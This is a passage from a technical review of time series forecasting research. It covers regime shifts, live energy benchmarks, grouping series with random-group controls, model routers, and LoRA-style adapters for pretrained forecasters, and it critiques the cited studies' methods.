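A common kind of monitoring, which measures the distance between the distributions of new and old values, would have missed the weekend failure. By this measure, San Diego's weekends differed least from the reference data and its off-peak hours differed most, yet off-peak errors were about a third lower. The distance mostly reflects changes in level, which the models remove when they normalise the window. The comparison also depends on how error is measured. Chronos-2's percentage error in San Diego was 63%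 higher off-peak than at peak times, because the errors are divided by smaller car counts.

### Changes that are already in the window

Choi and colleagues, who found that their classifier identified large breaks from Chronos-2's internal representations more reliably than small ones, ran the same tests on two other pretrained models, MOMENT and TOTEM. As the changes became smaller, the classifier began to miss them first in TOTEM's representations, where it mistook shifts in mean for series without any change. It could still detect small changes in variance from the representations of Chronos-2 and MOMENT. The same break can therefore be detectable in one pretrained model's representations but not in another's.

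The classifier's pattern of successes and failures was the same when the researchers drew $\phi$, the coefficient for how strongly each value depends on the previous one, at random between 0.3 and 0.9 for each window, so it was not simply picking up $\phi$.

The representations of all three models also changed gradually as $\phi$ passed 1, the point at which a series no longer returns to its average. The best forecast changes gradually there too, although statisticians treat $\phi=1$ as a sharp boundary. If a series is 10 units above its average, the best forecast 12 steps ahead is 8.9 units above it for $\phi=0.99$ and 10 for $\phi=1$.

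These tests involved no forecasts, so a model that registers a shift may still give too much weight to the old level.

### Electricity prices in spikes and in a crisis

*Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing* (2026) distinguishes local events, which begin and end, from lasting changes in the process that generates the data. A benchmark without lasting changes cannot separate models that recover after a shock from models that never adjust. Electricity prices show both local events and lasting changes.

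Pan and Ezzat (2026), in *Evaluating Time Series Foundation Models for Electricity Price Forecasting*, studied the local events. They forecast hourly American prices one day ahead throughout 2025, after the training data of most of the pretrained models had ended. They counted an hour as a spike if its price was among the lowest or highest 5% of the year. The table gives mean absolute errors. The extra inputs are electricity demand, solar generation and fuel prices.

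| | Other hours | Spikes | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 4.17 | 9.50 | 128% |
| Chronos-2 with extra inputs | 3.71 | 7.69 | 108% |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 4.33 | 10.71 | 147% |
| AutoARIMA with extra inputs | 4.18 | 8.78 | 110% |
| CING-LEAR, a linear model for electricity prices | 3.82 | 7.62 | 99% |
| TFT, a network trained on these prices | 7.71 | 8.97 | 16% |
| Average of CING-LEAR and Chronos-2 with extra inputs | 3.56 | 7.22 | 103% |

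TFT's error barely rises during spikes, but only because it is also high in all other hours, so a small relative increase is not evidence that a model is robust.

As with the traffic transitions, the researchers selected the spikes by their outcomes. Good forecasts are normally less extreme than outcomes, so a doubled error in spikes does not prove a defect. The extra inputs reduced Chronos-2's error by 19% in spikes and by 11% in other hours, so part of the difficulty in spikes came from missing information. CING-LEAR, which Ezzat co-developed, did about as well as Chronos-2 with the same kind of inputs. Averaging the two models' forecasts gave the lowest error in both spikes and other hours, which suggests that a specialised local method and a global one make partly different mistakes.

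*Electricity Price Forecasting* (2026) studies a lasting change by splitting three years of European prices by date into a period before the energy crisis, the crisis (September 2021 to mid-January 2023) and the year after it. The paper's models, which combine linear models, neural networks and continual updating, became less accurate during the crisis, but their mean absolute error was still about 18% below that of the benchmark models. Splitting by date is fairer to forecasters than selecting extreme hours, because the crisis period also includes calm days.

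### Forecasts made before the outcome exists

Researchers who split past data into segments may choose the segments after seeing where a model fails. Live benchmarks avoid this problem and contamination because the models forecast before the outcomes exist.

*TS-Arena* (2025) is such a platform for energy data. It covers 186 series of electricity prices, consumption and generation from Germany, Finland and the United States, grouped into 14 daily challenges. When a round opens, each model receives the latest 1,000 values and must submit its forecast before the next value appears, which takes at most an hour. The forecasts cover one day in 15-minute steps or three days in hourly steps.

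Models join the platform at different times, so their average errors cover different seasons. The platform therefore also rates them with the Elo system from chess, which compares models in pairs. In each round that both models took part in, the one with the lower MASE wins.

The first results come from a replay of 2025 with more than 5,000 rounds, in which each model entered after its release date. Chronos-2 had the highest rating at 1289, followed by TiRex (1270), Moirai 2.0 (1263) and TimesFM-2.5 (1240). These differences are smaller than the uncertainty of about ±90 points. That estimate may be too small, because the method only shuffles the order of the rounds and does not account for how results might differ in another year. The seasonal naive forecast, the best of the simple baselines, rated only 922. Newer versions of Moirai and TimesFM rated higher than their predecessors.

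The models' ranking depended on the kind of series. For the German series in 15-minute steps, TiRex did best on prices and generation, but the older Chronos-Bolt did best on consumption. For the hourly German series, Chronos-2 did best on consumption and generation, and TiRex did best on prices. Consumption was by far the easiest to forecast. In 15-minute steps, TiRex had a MASE of 0.27 on consumption, 0.71 on prices and 0.85 on generation.

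*TS-Arena* leaves out generation from hard coal and natural gas. These plants stand idle for long periods, then start suddenly depending on weather and demand, and all the models forecast their output badly from past values alone. Leaving them out is reasonable for a benchmark without extra inputs, but it removes the series in which regimes change most abruptly. The live scores are therefore probably better than anyone forecasting such series should expect.

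*Impermanent* (2026) follows the same principle. A third live benchmark, *LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), covers more kinds of data, with 17 public streams from 11 domains, including weather, river flow, Bitcoin prices, Wikipedia page views and earthquake counts. It also evaluates each model only from the day the model joins, and it measures how much each model's error fluctuates over time. The first results, for June 2026, cover eight pretrained models and four classical methods on the ten streams that had no gaps.

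Five pretrained models each had the lowest squared error in at least one of the seven domains: Chronos-2 on Bitcoin and page views, TiRex on air quality and river flow, TimesFM-2.5 on earthquakes, Sundial on ocean data and Moirai 2.0 on weather. But five of the domains consist of a single stream over one month, so this is weak evidence that any model specialises in a domain. When the flow of the Potomac river dropped quickly, all the plotted forecasts fell too slowly, and several models underestimated a sharp rise in air pollution.

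The paper reports that model rankings on live data differ sharply from the static leaderboards. Ranked by CRPS, Moirai 2.0 and Toto 1.0 rose to the top, while Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5 fell towards the bottom. The paper attributes this mainly to some models being more robust than others when the data change.

Another possible explanation is that some methods were tested on different periods from the others, or that the organisers scored them differently. The detailed scores split the methods into two groups. On Bitcoin, Chronos-2 has a lower squared error than Moirai 2.0 but a CRPS 14 times as high. Chronos-2, TimesFM-2.5, TiRex and the four classical methods all have a CRPS about 7 to 14 times their percentage error, while for the other five models the two numbers are close. At a San Francisco weather station, the fluctuation score is between 25 and 28 for the same seven methods and below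 4 for the other five. The seven range from a seasonal naive forecast to Chronos-2, so they are unlikely to agree this closely by chance.

Weekly CRPS rankings from the end of June to late July add to the doubt. Chronos-2, TiRex, TimesFM-2.5 and TabPFN-TS each ranked first in at least one week, although Chronos-2, TiRex and TimesFM-2.5 had ranked behind all the other pretrained models in June. Either a few weeks of data are too few for a stable ranking, or the scoring changed between the two analyses.

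## Trials of grouping the series

A retailer whose products follow different rules can split its sales series into groups and train one model per group. Each model then has fewer rules to fit, and it still learns from many more series than a local model does. Grouped models often beat a single global model, but that alone doesn't show that the groups were well chosen, because ten models also have ten times as many parameters as one.

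The control for this comes from Montero-Manso and Hyndman, who split M4's monthly series at random into ten groups. Fitting a linear model to each group gave better forecasts than fitting a single linear model to all the series. The ten models already did well with 20 past values as input, so about 200 coefficients were enough for 48,000 series. Random splitting also helped in most of the other competition collections they tried, as long as the single model was too simple for the data.

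The gain from random groups is a little puzzling, because ten least-squares fits, each on 4,800 well-behaved series, should arrive at nearly the same coefficients, and the gain should vanish. A few extreme series may be responsible. They have great influence on a least-squares fit, and after a random split each one distorts only the fit for its own tenth of the collection. Montero-Manso and Hyndman attribute the gain to added capacity in general. To show that groups are well chosen, a researcher has to beat random groups of the same number and size, and several of the studies below leave out this comparison.

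### How to form the groups

The easiest way to group series is by known labels such as department, region or measurement frequency, which a new product has from its first day. On M4, using one network per frequency closed most of the gap to ARIMA. But labels can also produce poor groups, and on the simulated GalaxyTS data, grouping by overlapping families closed only 9% of the specialisation gap.

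A clustering algorithm like k-means can also group series by features such as trend, seasonality and volatility. It doesn't use forecast errors, so its groups may not improve accuracy. In Sonnleitner's tests, more uniform groups sometimes gave worse forecasts. Montero-Manso and Hyndman argue that it is impossible to say how related a group of series is without specifying the forecasting model and the error measure. For example, two series may need separate linear models and still be easy for one neural network to forecast together.

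Sorting by forecast error avoids this problem by giving each series to the model that forecasts it best, but chance then affects the sorting. For example, the retailer might have 24 months of data on each of the earlier products with AR(1) coefficients of 0.6 and 0.4, and split them into two groups by whether the estimated coefficient is above 0.5. The estimates have a standard error of about 0.18, so 28% of the products would land in the wrong group.

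The result depends on which data the retailer uses to fit the two group models:

| | Group coefficients | Added squared error |
|---|---|---|
| No groups | 0.50 | 0.010 |
| Sorting and fitting on the same 24 months | 0.66 and 0.34 | 0.022 |
| Sorting on 24 months, fitting on other data | 0.54 and 0.46 | 0.008 |
| Sorting on 240 months, fitting on other data | 0.59 and 0.41 | 0.001 |

When the retailer uses the same months to group the products and to estimate each group's coefficient, the chance variation that puts a product in the "high" group also raises that group's coefficient. Grouping then costs more than twice as much as pooling. Using separate data for the two steps removes this bias, but grouping still offers little gain when histories are short.

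### Ensembles of localised models

The winner of the M4 competition in 2018 already grouped series by forecast error. *Ensembles of Localised Models for Time Series Forecasting* (Godahewa, Bandara and colleagues, 2020) describes the method, called an ensemble of specialists. The method assigned the series to several networks at random, measured on held-out data which networks forecast each series best, and trained each network on the series it forecast well. It repeated the last two steps until the held-out error began to rise. The final forecast for a series combined the forecasts of the networks that specialised in it.

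When each series is assigned to only one group, a series in the wrong group gets the wrong model. To reduce this risk, Godahewa and colleagues clustered the same collection many times, with different numbers of groups or different random starts. They trained a model for every group in every clustering and averaged the forecasts for each series. The clusterings were based on features, based on a distance between the curves, or random. On eight public collections, the ensembles were significantly more accurate than plain global models and local methods.

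Averaging would explain part of this gain even if the groups meant nothing. For $K$ forecasts $f_k$ of a value $y$, with mean $\bar f$,

$$(\bar f-y)^2=\frac1K\sum_k (f_k-y)^2-\frac1K\sum_k (f_k-\bar f)^2 .$$

If two models forecast 90 and 110 and the true value is 104, their squared errors are 196 and 36, which average 116. The mean forecast of 100 has a squared error of 16. The difference of 100 comes from the models' disagreement, and models trained on random groups of series disagree too.

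### Sorting by validation error, with a way back

In April 2026, Ma, López-Oriona and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Multivariate Time Series under Predictive Heterogeneity*, combined sorting by error with a rule for abandoning groups that don't help. They cut every series by time into a training, a validation and a test period, and then proceed as follows:

1. Train one global network on the training periods of all series.
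2. Put the series into $K$ starting groups, for example at random, and train one network per group. Each starts from the global network's parameters, and a penalty keeps it from moving far away from them.
3. Measure the error of every group network on every series in the validation period, and move each series to the network with the lowest error.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no series moves or the maximum number of rounds is reached.
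5. For each group, compare the validation error of its own network with that of the global network on the same series. If the group's network is worse, use the global network for that group.
6. Freeze these decisions, retrain on the training and validation periods together, and measure the test error once.

The penalty in step 2 works like the pull towards the mean in empirical Bayes. The researchers sort the series with the Huber loss, which squares small errors but grows only linearly for large ones, so a single road accident has less influence on which group a series joins. They choose $K$ on the validation period.

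In these tests on traffic data from the San Francisco Bay Area, one series is, unusually, a whole day of readings from all sensors. PEMS-BAY has 180 days of speeds from 325 sensors, and PEMS-SF has 440 days of lane occupancy from 963 sensors. The method therefore groups days, and the test period is the last part of each day. Using a separate network for each day worked badly, as expected with so little data. On PEMS-SF, the mean absolute error of this approach ten minutes ahead was more than twice that of the global network.

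The table shows how much each kind of grouping reduced the global network's MSE. Every grouping used seven groups, the number chosen for the new method using the validation data. The feature groups use only the mean and standard deviation of each day.

| | PEMS-BAY, 5 minutes ahead | PEMS-BAY, 30 minutes ahead | PEMS-SF, 10 minutes ahead | PEMS-SF, 60 minutes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random groups | 8.3% | 11.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
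| Feature groups | 10.6% | 15.0% | 7.6% | 7.3% |
| Groups by validation error | 18.1% | 23.8% | 16.6% | 25.0% |

On PEMS-BAY, random groups give almost half of the new method's gain. Extra training may be one reason, since the group networks start from the trained global network. On PEMS-SF, random groups give no gain, partly because step 5 returned 86% of the days to the global network. The new method still has a large advantage over random groups on both datasets, and 84% to 98% of the days had a lower error than with the global network. This is good evidence that sorting by error finds real differences between days. The advantage over feature groups is less impressive, because two summary numbers per day describe traffic poorly.

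The groups may separate types of day, such as weekdays and weekends. The networks receive only sensor readings, so a global network that also received the day of the week might achieve part of the gain.

The fallback in step 5, which Ma and colleagues present as a safeguard against negative transfer, is weak. With three groups on PEMS-SF, no day fell back, yet the error an hour ahead was 11.7% higher than the global network's. With two random groups, half of the days fell back and the error still rose by 20%, so the other half must have become much worse. One reason is that step 5 compares errors only one step ahead. Another is that it uses the same validation period on which each day was assigned to its best network, so a network that did best by luck also has an advantage in the comparison. A third data period, used only for the fallback decision, would fix the second problem.

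### Electricity load

Electricity load is well suited to grouping because factories run day and night while homes have morning and evening peaks. *Globalization for Scalable Short-term Load Forecasting* uses hourly data from 42 areas of Alberta between 2011 and 2023 and tests two ways of forming groups. The first fits a separate model to each area and clusters the areas by the models' coefficients or feature importances. The second clusters single forecasting situations, each being one hour in one area with its recent load and weather, and gives more weight to the inputs that the global model relied on most.

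The table shows the mean absolute error one hour ahead in 2023, as a percentage of each area's highest load. Ridge regression is a linear model that penalizes large coefficients, and XGBoost, like LightGBM, uses boosted trees.

| | One model per area | One global model | Groups of areas | Groups of situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | **2.14** | 2.19 | 2.15 | 2.19 |
| XGBoost | 2.35 | 2.28 | 2.26 | 2.23 |
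| LightGBM | 2.35 | 2.28 | 2.27 | 2.22 |

Pooling the areas into one global model made trees more accurate but ridge regression less accurate. Grouping the areas undid most of the loss for ridge regression, but the grouped models were still no better than separate ones, as the theory predicts for linear models with a decade of hourly data. Trees gained about 3% from pooling and roughly another 2% from grouping situations, but every version was still less accurate than separate linear models. The researchers also recommend pooling to help trees cope with changes such as the pandemic or wildfires. However, trees gained at most 2% from pooling in the areas with such changes, compared with almost 5% in the stable areas.

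These differences are small, they come from a single test year, and the tables include no random groups. The finding that the best grouping depends on the type of model seems solid, and it fits the argument that relatedness has no meaning without a model.

In *Extending Load Forecasting from Zonal Aggregates to Individual Nodes*, Triebe, Passow and colleagues (2025) forecast the load of a utility in the central United States one day ahead at each of its more than 100 grid nodes, then added up the forecasts. They compared one global model with three models for groups of nodes that k-means had formed from eleven features.

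| | Mean absolute error, sum of all nodes (MW) | Mean absolute error, single nodes (MW) | Scaled squared error, single nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One global model | 12.75 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| Three grouped models | 11.92 | 0.39 | 0.74 |

Grouping reduced the error of the total by 6.5% but made the forecasts for single nodes slightly worse. Triebe and colleagues suggest that the single-node forecasts got worse because each grouped model learns from fewer nodes and overfits their erratic loads. They think the total improved because three separately trained models make less similar mistakes, so more of them cancel. One model for all nodes tends to miss in the same direction at many of them, and these misses add up in the total. If the second explanation is right, three random groups would also have improved the total, but the study did not test them.

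Grouping also had less heterogeneity to remove in their model, because every node already had its own trend and seasonal pattern. The nodes shared only the networks for recent load and temperature.

### A placebo test on investment data

Roshka (2026), in *Global Persistence, Local Residual Structure*, ran the random-group control a thousand times on 93 quarterly series from 2005 to 2025. Of these, 82 each give the rank of one large American firm's investment among the others, and 11 are economic and institutional series such as oil prices and interest rates.

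The forecast has two stages. In the first, every series returns towards its own mean $\bar y_i$ at a speed $\rho$ that all series share:

$$\hat y_{i,t+1}=\bar y_i+\rho\,(y_{i,t}-\bar y_i).$$

The second stage forecasts the first stage's next errors from the latest errors of other series, through a few common factors. The global version draws its factors from all 93 series. The grouped version estimates separate factors for three blocks: technology and healthcare firms (25), diversified firms (23), and the economic and institutional series (11). The other 34 firms keep the global factors. The blocks therefore also determine which series are used to forecast each other.

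Grouping the series raised $R^2$, the share of variance explained, from 0.630 to 0.677 over ten test years, which cut the squared error by about 13%. Most of the gain came from technology and healthcare firms. The diversified firms were a clear case of negative transfer. Their $R^2$ was 0.415 with the first stage alone, fell to 0.392 when they shared factors with all the other firms, and rose to 0.449 when they had their own factors.

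For the placebo test, Roshka shuffled the series 1,000 times into random blocks of the same sizes. The average change was −0.004, and the best shuffle gained 0.023, less than half of the real gain of 0.047. Random groups helped on M4 but did slight harm here, probably because there was less data. A random block of 23 series with 20 quarters each is too small to estimate its own factors well, whereas a random tenth of M4's monthly series is much larger.

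Roshka had looked at results from the test years when choosing the blocks, which could inflate the gain. A stricter test used blocks chosen only from data up to 2014 and kept them fixed for 2015 to 2024. The gain was 0.050 and positive in all ten years. The grouped model did worse when each block had its own speed $\rho$ ($R^2$ of 0.661), so the best version used the same speed for all blocks and let only the rest of the model differ between them.

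Grouping gave no gain on two other panels, with 146 and 270 series. When Roshka divided the 146 firms' investment by their assets instead of their revenue, grouping gave a gain of 0.018, although the firms were split into two groups alphabetically. Roshka reads this as a sign that grouping works when firms differ enough in how persistent their investment is. But an alphabetical split does not put firms with similar behaviour together, so this gain looks more like the one from M4's random groups. The evidence for meaningful blocks rests on the 93-series panel and a European extension, where the gain was smaller (0.017).

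### Choosing a forecaster for each series

A router picks one or more models for each series without changing the models. *FAME* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a router built for a Chinese company with more than 5,000 vending machines. The company needs forecasts of each product's daily sales in each machine for the next 14 days. The router picks from ten models, from exponential smoothing to boosted trees and neural networks.

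The researchers train all ten forecasters and measure their errors on every series in a validation period. They also describe each series by features such as the length of its history, its share of days without sales, its weekly pattern, its product category and its sensitivity to the weather. A small network then learns to predict from these features which forecasters will do well. In use, the system runs at most two forecasters per series and takes a weighted average of their forecasts.

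| | MSE | Forecasters run per series |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM for every series | 1.579 | 1 |
| Average of all ten | 1.566 | 10 |
| Clustering the series, then forecasting | 1.523 | 1 |
| Hand-written rules | 1.489 | 1 |
| Router, one forecaster | 1.421 | 1 |
| Router, up to two forecasters | 1.384 | 1.92 |
| Best forecaster of each series in the validation period | 1.326 | 1 |

The router beat the best single forecaster by 12.4%, while clustering beat that forecaster by only 3.6%. The method in the bottom row, which keeps for each product whichever forecaster did best in the validation period, did better than the router. Li and colleagues treat this method as a reference point, but they also state that it uses no test data, so a company could use it in practice.

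LightGBM's mean absolute error of 1.348 also seems inconsistent with its MSE of 1.579. The MSE cannot be smaller than the square of the mean absolute error, here 1.82, if both averages cover the same forecasts on the same scale, so the exact size of the gain on this dataset is doubtful. The router also did better than the best single forecaster on two public retail collections, M5 and Favorita, where its total absolute error was about 10% lower.

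Zhang and colleagues had found that the features of a series hardly helped in choosing among pretrained models. They helped this router more because its candidates differ much more from each other. ARIMA did best on products with short, steady histories, a network called TimeMixer on long histories with a strong weekly pattern, and LightGBM in half of the twelve categories. When the researchers added the pretrained forecaster Chronos as an eleventh candidate on the public data, the router chose it for only 9% to 11% of the series, and the error fell by a further 2%. The company already uses the forecasts to plan its deliveries, but the reported 6.4% reduction in empty machine slots compared with the old rules comes from a simulation on past data.

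### When grouping hurts

Grouping reduces accuracy when the groups are small. In the example with 24 months of data, separate estimation adds about three times as much error as pooling (0.031 against 0.010), so a group needs more than three products before its own coefficient improves accuracy, even if every product is in the right group. For a model with a hundred parameters that are equally hard to estimate, a group needs about 300 products. Triebe and colleagues stopped at three groups for this reason.

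Unstable group membership is harder to notice. A product near the border between two groups can switch groups whenever the retailer repeats the sorting, and its forecast then jumps although its sales have not changed. Ma and colleagues list assigning each series to a single group among their method's limitations and suggest giving each series a weight in several groups instead. They also warn that the results depend on how typical the validation period is. If the retailer sorts its products using data from November and December, the groups will suit Christmas sales better than sales in the rest of the year.

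New series have no validation errors to sort by. Ma and colleagues propose comparing the short-term errors of all the group networks and the global network on the start of a new series, then using the most accurate one. For a product in its first weeks, this comparison is mostly noise, for the reasons given in the sorting example. Li and colleagues left out products with fewer than 15 days of activity, so they did not test their router on products that new. With a global model, there is no group to choose. The global Alberta models forecast the load of whole regions and of the province, which were not among their training series, with average errors of 1% to 4% of the highest load. This is an easier test than forecasting a new product, because those loads are sums of the areas in the training data. Still, the retailer is probably best off starting every new product on the global model and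 moving it to a group once it has enough history.

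## Trials of fine-tuning and adapters for pretrained forecasters

A retailer may use a pretrained forecaster for all its products and find that it works well for groceries but badly for toys. Sorting the products into groups doesn't help by itself, because the same fixed parameters still forecast every group. The retailer has four ways to improve the toy forecasts:

- Fine-tune the model on the sales of all products. The result suits the retailer's data better, but groceries and toys still share every parameter.
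- Fine-tune one copy per group. The toy copy can then follow its own rule, but it learns only from toys, and the retailer has to store several large networks.
- Keep the pretrained parameters fixed and train a small adapter for each group or each product.
- Train nothing, and pass the sales of other toys to the model as context whenever it forecasts a toy.

### Low-rank adaptation

Most of a network's parameters sit in large weight matrices, which its layers multiply with their inputs. Full fine-tuning changes every entry of these matrices. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a method from research on language models, leaves a matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

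$$W=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA,\qquad B\in\mathbb{R}^{d\times r},\quad A\in\mathbb{R}^{r\times k}.$$

Only $A$ and $B$ are trained, and the rank $r$ is much smaller than $d$ and $k$. If $d$ and $k$ are both 1,000, $W_0$ has a million entries, while $A$ and $B$ together have 16,000 at rank 8. The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. The common choice of $\alpha=16$ and $r=8$ doubles the product.

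*FedChronos* (2026) applies the method to a small Chronos model and adapts only two kinds of matrices in each attention layer. Training starts with random numbers in $A$ and zeros in $B$, so at first the adapted model makes the same forecasts as the original. *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* (Laglil, Pracca and colleagues, 2026) explains that the user can add $BA$ to $W_0$ after training, and forecasting then takes no longer than before. The retailer can instead keep one base model and switch adapters. If each adapter is 1.6% of the model's size, twenty of them take up about a third as much space as one extra copy of the model.

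An adapter's low rank restricts the kind of change that training can make, though not its size, which reduces the risk of overfitting. The rank doesn't determine which series should share an adapter.

### One budget, several ways to assign it

Khoury and colleagues, who built the GalaxyTS simulations, studied that question on eleven real datasets in October 2026. Four contain readings from electrical transformers, four contain traffic flow, and the other three cover electricity use, road occupancy and weather. For each dataset they trained the linear model DLinear and two transformer networks, PatchTST and iTransformer, to forecast 96 or 720 steps from 96 past values. They then froze these models and trained corrections to their forecasts.

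The corrections use low-rank matrices, as LoRA does, but change the forecast at the end instead of the weights inside the network. For series $c$, the corrected forecast is

$$\hat y_c=f(X)_c+\kappa\,a_c\sum_{e=1}^{4}\pi_{c,e}\,A_e z_c .$$

Here $f(X)_c$ is the frozen forecast and $z_c$ holds the features that the frozen model computes from the window. Each expert $A_e$ is a correction matrix of rank 16. The weights $\pi_{c,e}$ sum to 1 and set how much each expert contributes to the correction for series $c$. The factor $a_c$ converts the correction back to the scale of the series, and $\kappa$, which the researchers chose on validation data, can shrink the correction to zero.

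They compared several ways of setting the weights, most of them the same as in the simulations. The baseline is again one shared correction of equal size, here with rank 64. In the random and grouped versions, each series uses two experts equally. The grouped version again sorts the series by their estimated forecasting rules, and each series uses its own group's expert and the nearest other group's. The table shows how much each method reduced the frozen model's MSE on average.

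| | DLinear | PatchTST | iTransformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared correction | 1.0% | 5.8% | 0.6% |
| Two random experts per series | 0.9% | 6.3% | 1.2% |
| Experts by forecasting rule | 2.3% | 8.0% | 2.2% |
| Learned weights, fixed for each series | 3.6% | 12.4% | 7.6% |
| Weights from the current window | 10.5% | 6.5% | 0.5% |
| Weights from series and window | 11.5% | 10.4% | 7.2% |
| Separate correction for every series | 4.2% | 17.6% | 13.8% |

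On PatchTST, the shared correction provides almost half of the gain from learned weights, so a study without this baseline would have overstated the benefit of specialisation. Random assignment adds little to the shared correction. Grouping by forecasting rule beat random assignment in 49 of the 66 combinations of model, dataset and horizon, but it beat learned weights in only 15.

The gain varied widely between datasets. On PatchTST, learned weights reduced the shared correction's MSE by 14% to 22% on the four traffic-flow datasets, but by only 1.3% on average on the other seven. Traffic flow is recorded every five minutes, so a 96-value window covers eight hours and leaves out much of a sensor's daily pattern. The weights can store part of what months of training data show about that sensor. Road occupancy is recorded hourly, so the same window covers four days, and the gain was only 0.3%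 even though the dataset has 862 series. The datasets differ in other ways too, but this is what one would expect if series-specific parts mainly supply information missing from the window. Khoury and colleagues note that longer windows could change the benefit.

The separate corrections in the last row exceed the equal parameter budget, and with 862 series they need about 215 times as many parameters as the four experts. They work well on the transformers because every series has thousands of training values, enough to estimate its own correction. A retailer with 104 weeks of data per product can't expect the same results.

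Training the forecaster together with the experts, instead of freezing it, lowered the MSE by a further 1.7% for PatchTST and 3.8% for iTransformer, but took more than two and a half times as long.

### Why the linear forecaster prefers the current window

The ranking is reversed for DLinear, which gains 10.5% from weights that depend on the current window and 3.6% from weights that stay fixed for each series.

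DLinear multiplies past values by fixed coefficients. The experts are also linear, so if their weights are fixed, the corrected forecast for a series is still a linear function of its past. If the weights depend on the window, the model becomes nonlinear and can, for example, use different coefficients for rising and falling traffic. The transformers are already nonlinear and gain little from window-dependent weights.

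A further experiment supports this explanation. Khoury and colleagues trained a version that set the weights from the series and a different window of it. DLinear's gain dropped from 11.5% to 3.5%, about the same as with fixed weights. The gains of PatchTST and iTransformer fell by only about half a percentage point, so their weights had depended mainly on which series was being forecast. The researchers caution that the DLinear result may not mean that changing assignments over time is useful in general. It is weak evidence for regimes, because any added nonlinearity might have helped.

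### Persistent Closed-Form Routing

Learned weights need many small training steps. Persistent Closed-Form Routing, which Khoury and colleagues propose on the basis of these results, calculates them directly:

1. Freeze the trained forecaster and add four experts of rank 16, which have no effect at first.
2. Train the experts for two passes through the data, with every series using all four equally.
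3. Hold the experts fixed and calculate the best weights for each series.
4. Hold the weights fixed and train the experts for two more passes.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, and use validation data to choose when to stop and how strong the correction should be.

Step 3 is a small least-squares problem. Let $\varepsilon_c$ be the frozen model's errors on the training windows of series $c$, and let each column of $D_c$ contain the corrections that one expert would have made there. The weights solve

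$$\min_{\pi_c\ge 0,\ \sum_e\pi_{c,e}=1}\ \|\varepsilon_c-D_c\pi_c\|^2+\lambda_c\|\pi_c\|^2 .$$

Suppose the frozen forecast was 10 too low in one week and 20 too low in the next, for a total squared error of 500. One expert would have added 20 in both weeks, and another would have added 0 and then 10. Without the penalty, the best weights are 0.6 and 0.4, which give corrections of 12 and 16 and reduce the squared error to 20. Equal weights would reduce it to 25, and the better expert alone would reduce it to 100.

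Four experts have only 15 possible combinations, so finding an exact solution takes little computation. The method solves each combination with a formula and keeps the best. The penalty $\lambda_c$ pulls the weights towards equal shares, much as empirical Bayes pulls the coefficients of a series towards the average.

The table shows the average MSE reductions over horizons of 96, 192, 336 and 720 steps.

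| | DLinear | PatchTST | iTransformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with the frozen model | 3.86% | 14.25% | 10.22% |
| Same, with at most two experts per series | 3.63% | 13.31% | 8.56% |
| Compared with a shared correction of equal size | 1.87% | 9.19% | 9.82% |

The third row is the better measure of specialisation. The calculated weights are about as accurate as weights learned by gradient descent, so the method's main advantage is faster training on the two transformers. Its advantage over rival methods also depends on the budget. On DLinear, MoLE, which mixes linear models according to the calendar, reduced the MSE by 10.4% at its original size but by only 1.7% with the same expert budget and inputs as the new method. Another rival, δ-Adapter, had a lower average MSE but needed far more parameters.

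The method gives every series its own four weights, so the retailer would have to calculate them for each new product. The calculation takes little computing, but weights estimated from a few weeks of sales are noisy, and a sensible penalty would keep them close to equal at first.

### Models trained across domains

Khoury and colleagues trained each forecaster on the same dataset that they later corrected. A pretrained forecaster such as Chronos-2 or TimesFM has already been trained on millions of series of other kinds, so the same remedies could work better or worse for it. Few studies compare fine-tuning such models on each group of series with fine-tuning them on the whole collection. Lee, Ponti and Storkey (2026) make the most direct comparison in *Adapting Time Series Foundation Models through Data Mixtures*. They fine-tuned small versions of Chronos-Bolt and Moirai 1.1 on six datasets,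 mainly cloud-computing measurements and M4 series, and tested them on ten other datasets.

The MixFT method divides the data by window instead of by dataset. The pretrained model turns each window into a vector, and a Bayesian mixture model sorts the vectors into two clusters. Each cluster gets its own LoRA adapter. To forecast a new series, MixFT uses the adapter for the cluster that the series' window most probably belongs to. A single series can therefore use different adapters at different times.

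The table shows each method's average rank among the seven over the ten test datasets, where 1 is best.

| | Chronos-Bolt | Moirai 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| One adapter for all data | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| One adapter per dataset, averaged | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| One adapter per dataset, weighted for each window | 5.6 | 5.0 |
| Adapters that share datasets with learned weights | 2.8 | 3.7 |
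| One adapter per group of similar datasets | 5.3 | 3.7 |
| One adapter per cluster of windows (MixFT) | 2.0 | 2.1 |

Separate adapters for each dataset did badly. On Chronos-Bolt, the weighted version was worse than no fine-tuning on eight of the ten test datasets, and the averaged version was worse on all ten. None of the adapters had trained on the test datasets, so the result is little evidence of how well an adapter would work for a retailer that trains it on toy sales and uses it to forecast sales of the same toys.

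MixFT ranked first, but its MASE on Chronos-Bolt was on average only about 1.5% lower than that of the single shared adapter. The largest gain from fine-tuning came on one dataset of application metrics, where the shared adapter reduced the MASE from 3.49 to 1.06 and MixFT reduced it slightly further, to 0.99. The comparison didn't include a random division of the windows, so MixFT's advantage could partly come from having two adapters instead of one.

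Laglil and colleagues ran the largest set of per-dataset trials, on 95 settings from GIFT-Eval. They fine-tuned Chronos-2 and IBM's compact model TTM-R3 on each dataset separately, but did not train one model on all the datasets for comparison. The table shows Chronos-2's quantile loss relative to the seasonal naive forecast.

| | Small datasets | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.423 | 0.364 | 0.310 |
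| LoRA | 0.477 | 0.357 | 0.301 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.577 | 0.387 | 0.322 |

LoRA reduced the error by 2% to 3% on medium and large datasets and raised it by 13% on small ones. Full fine-tuning raised the error on datasets of every size, by 36% on small ones. The researchers conclude that LoRA suits a model of this size better. However, full fine-tuning used a learning rate ten times as high as LoRA's, and both ran for up to 4,000 steps however small the dataset was, so these settings may have caused some of the increase in error. Full fine-tuning hardly changed TTM-R3's accuracy.

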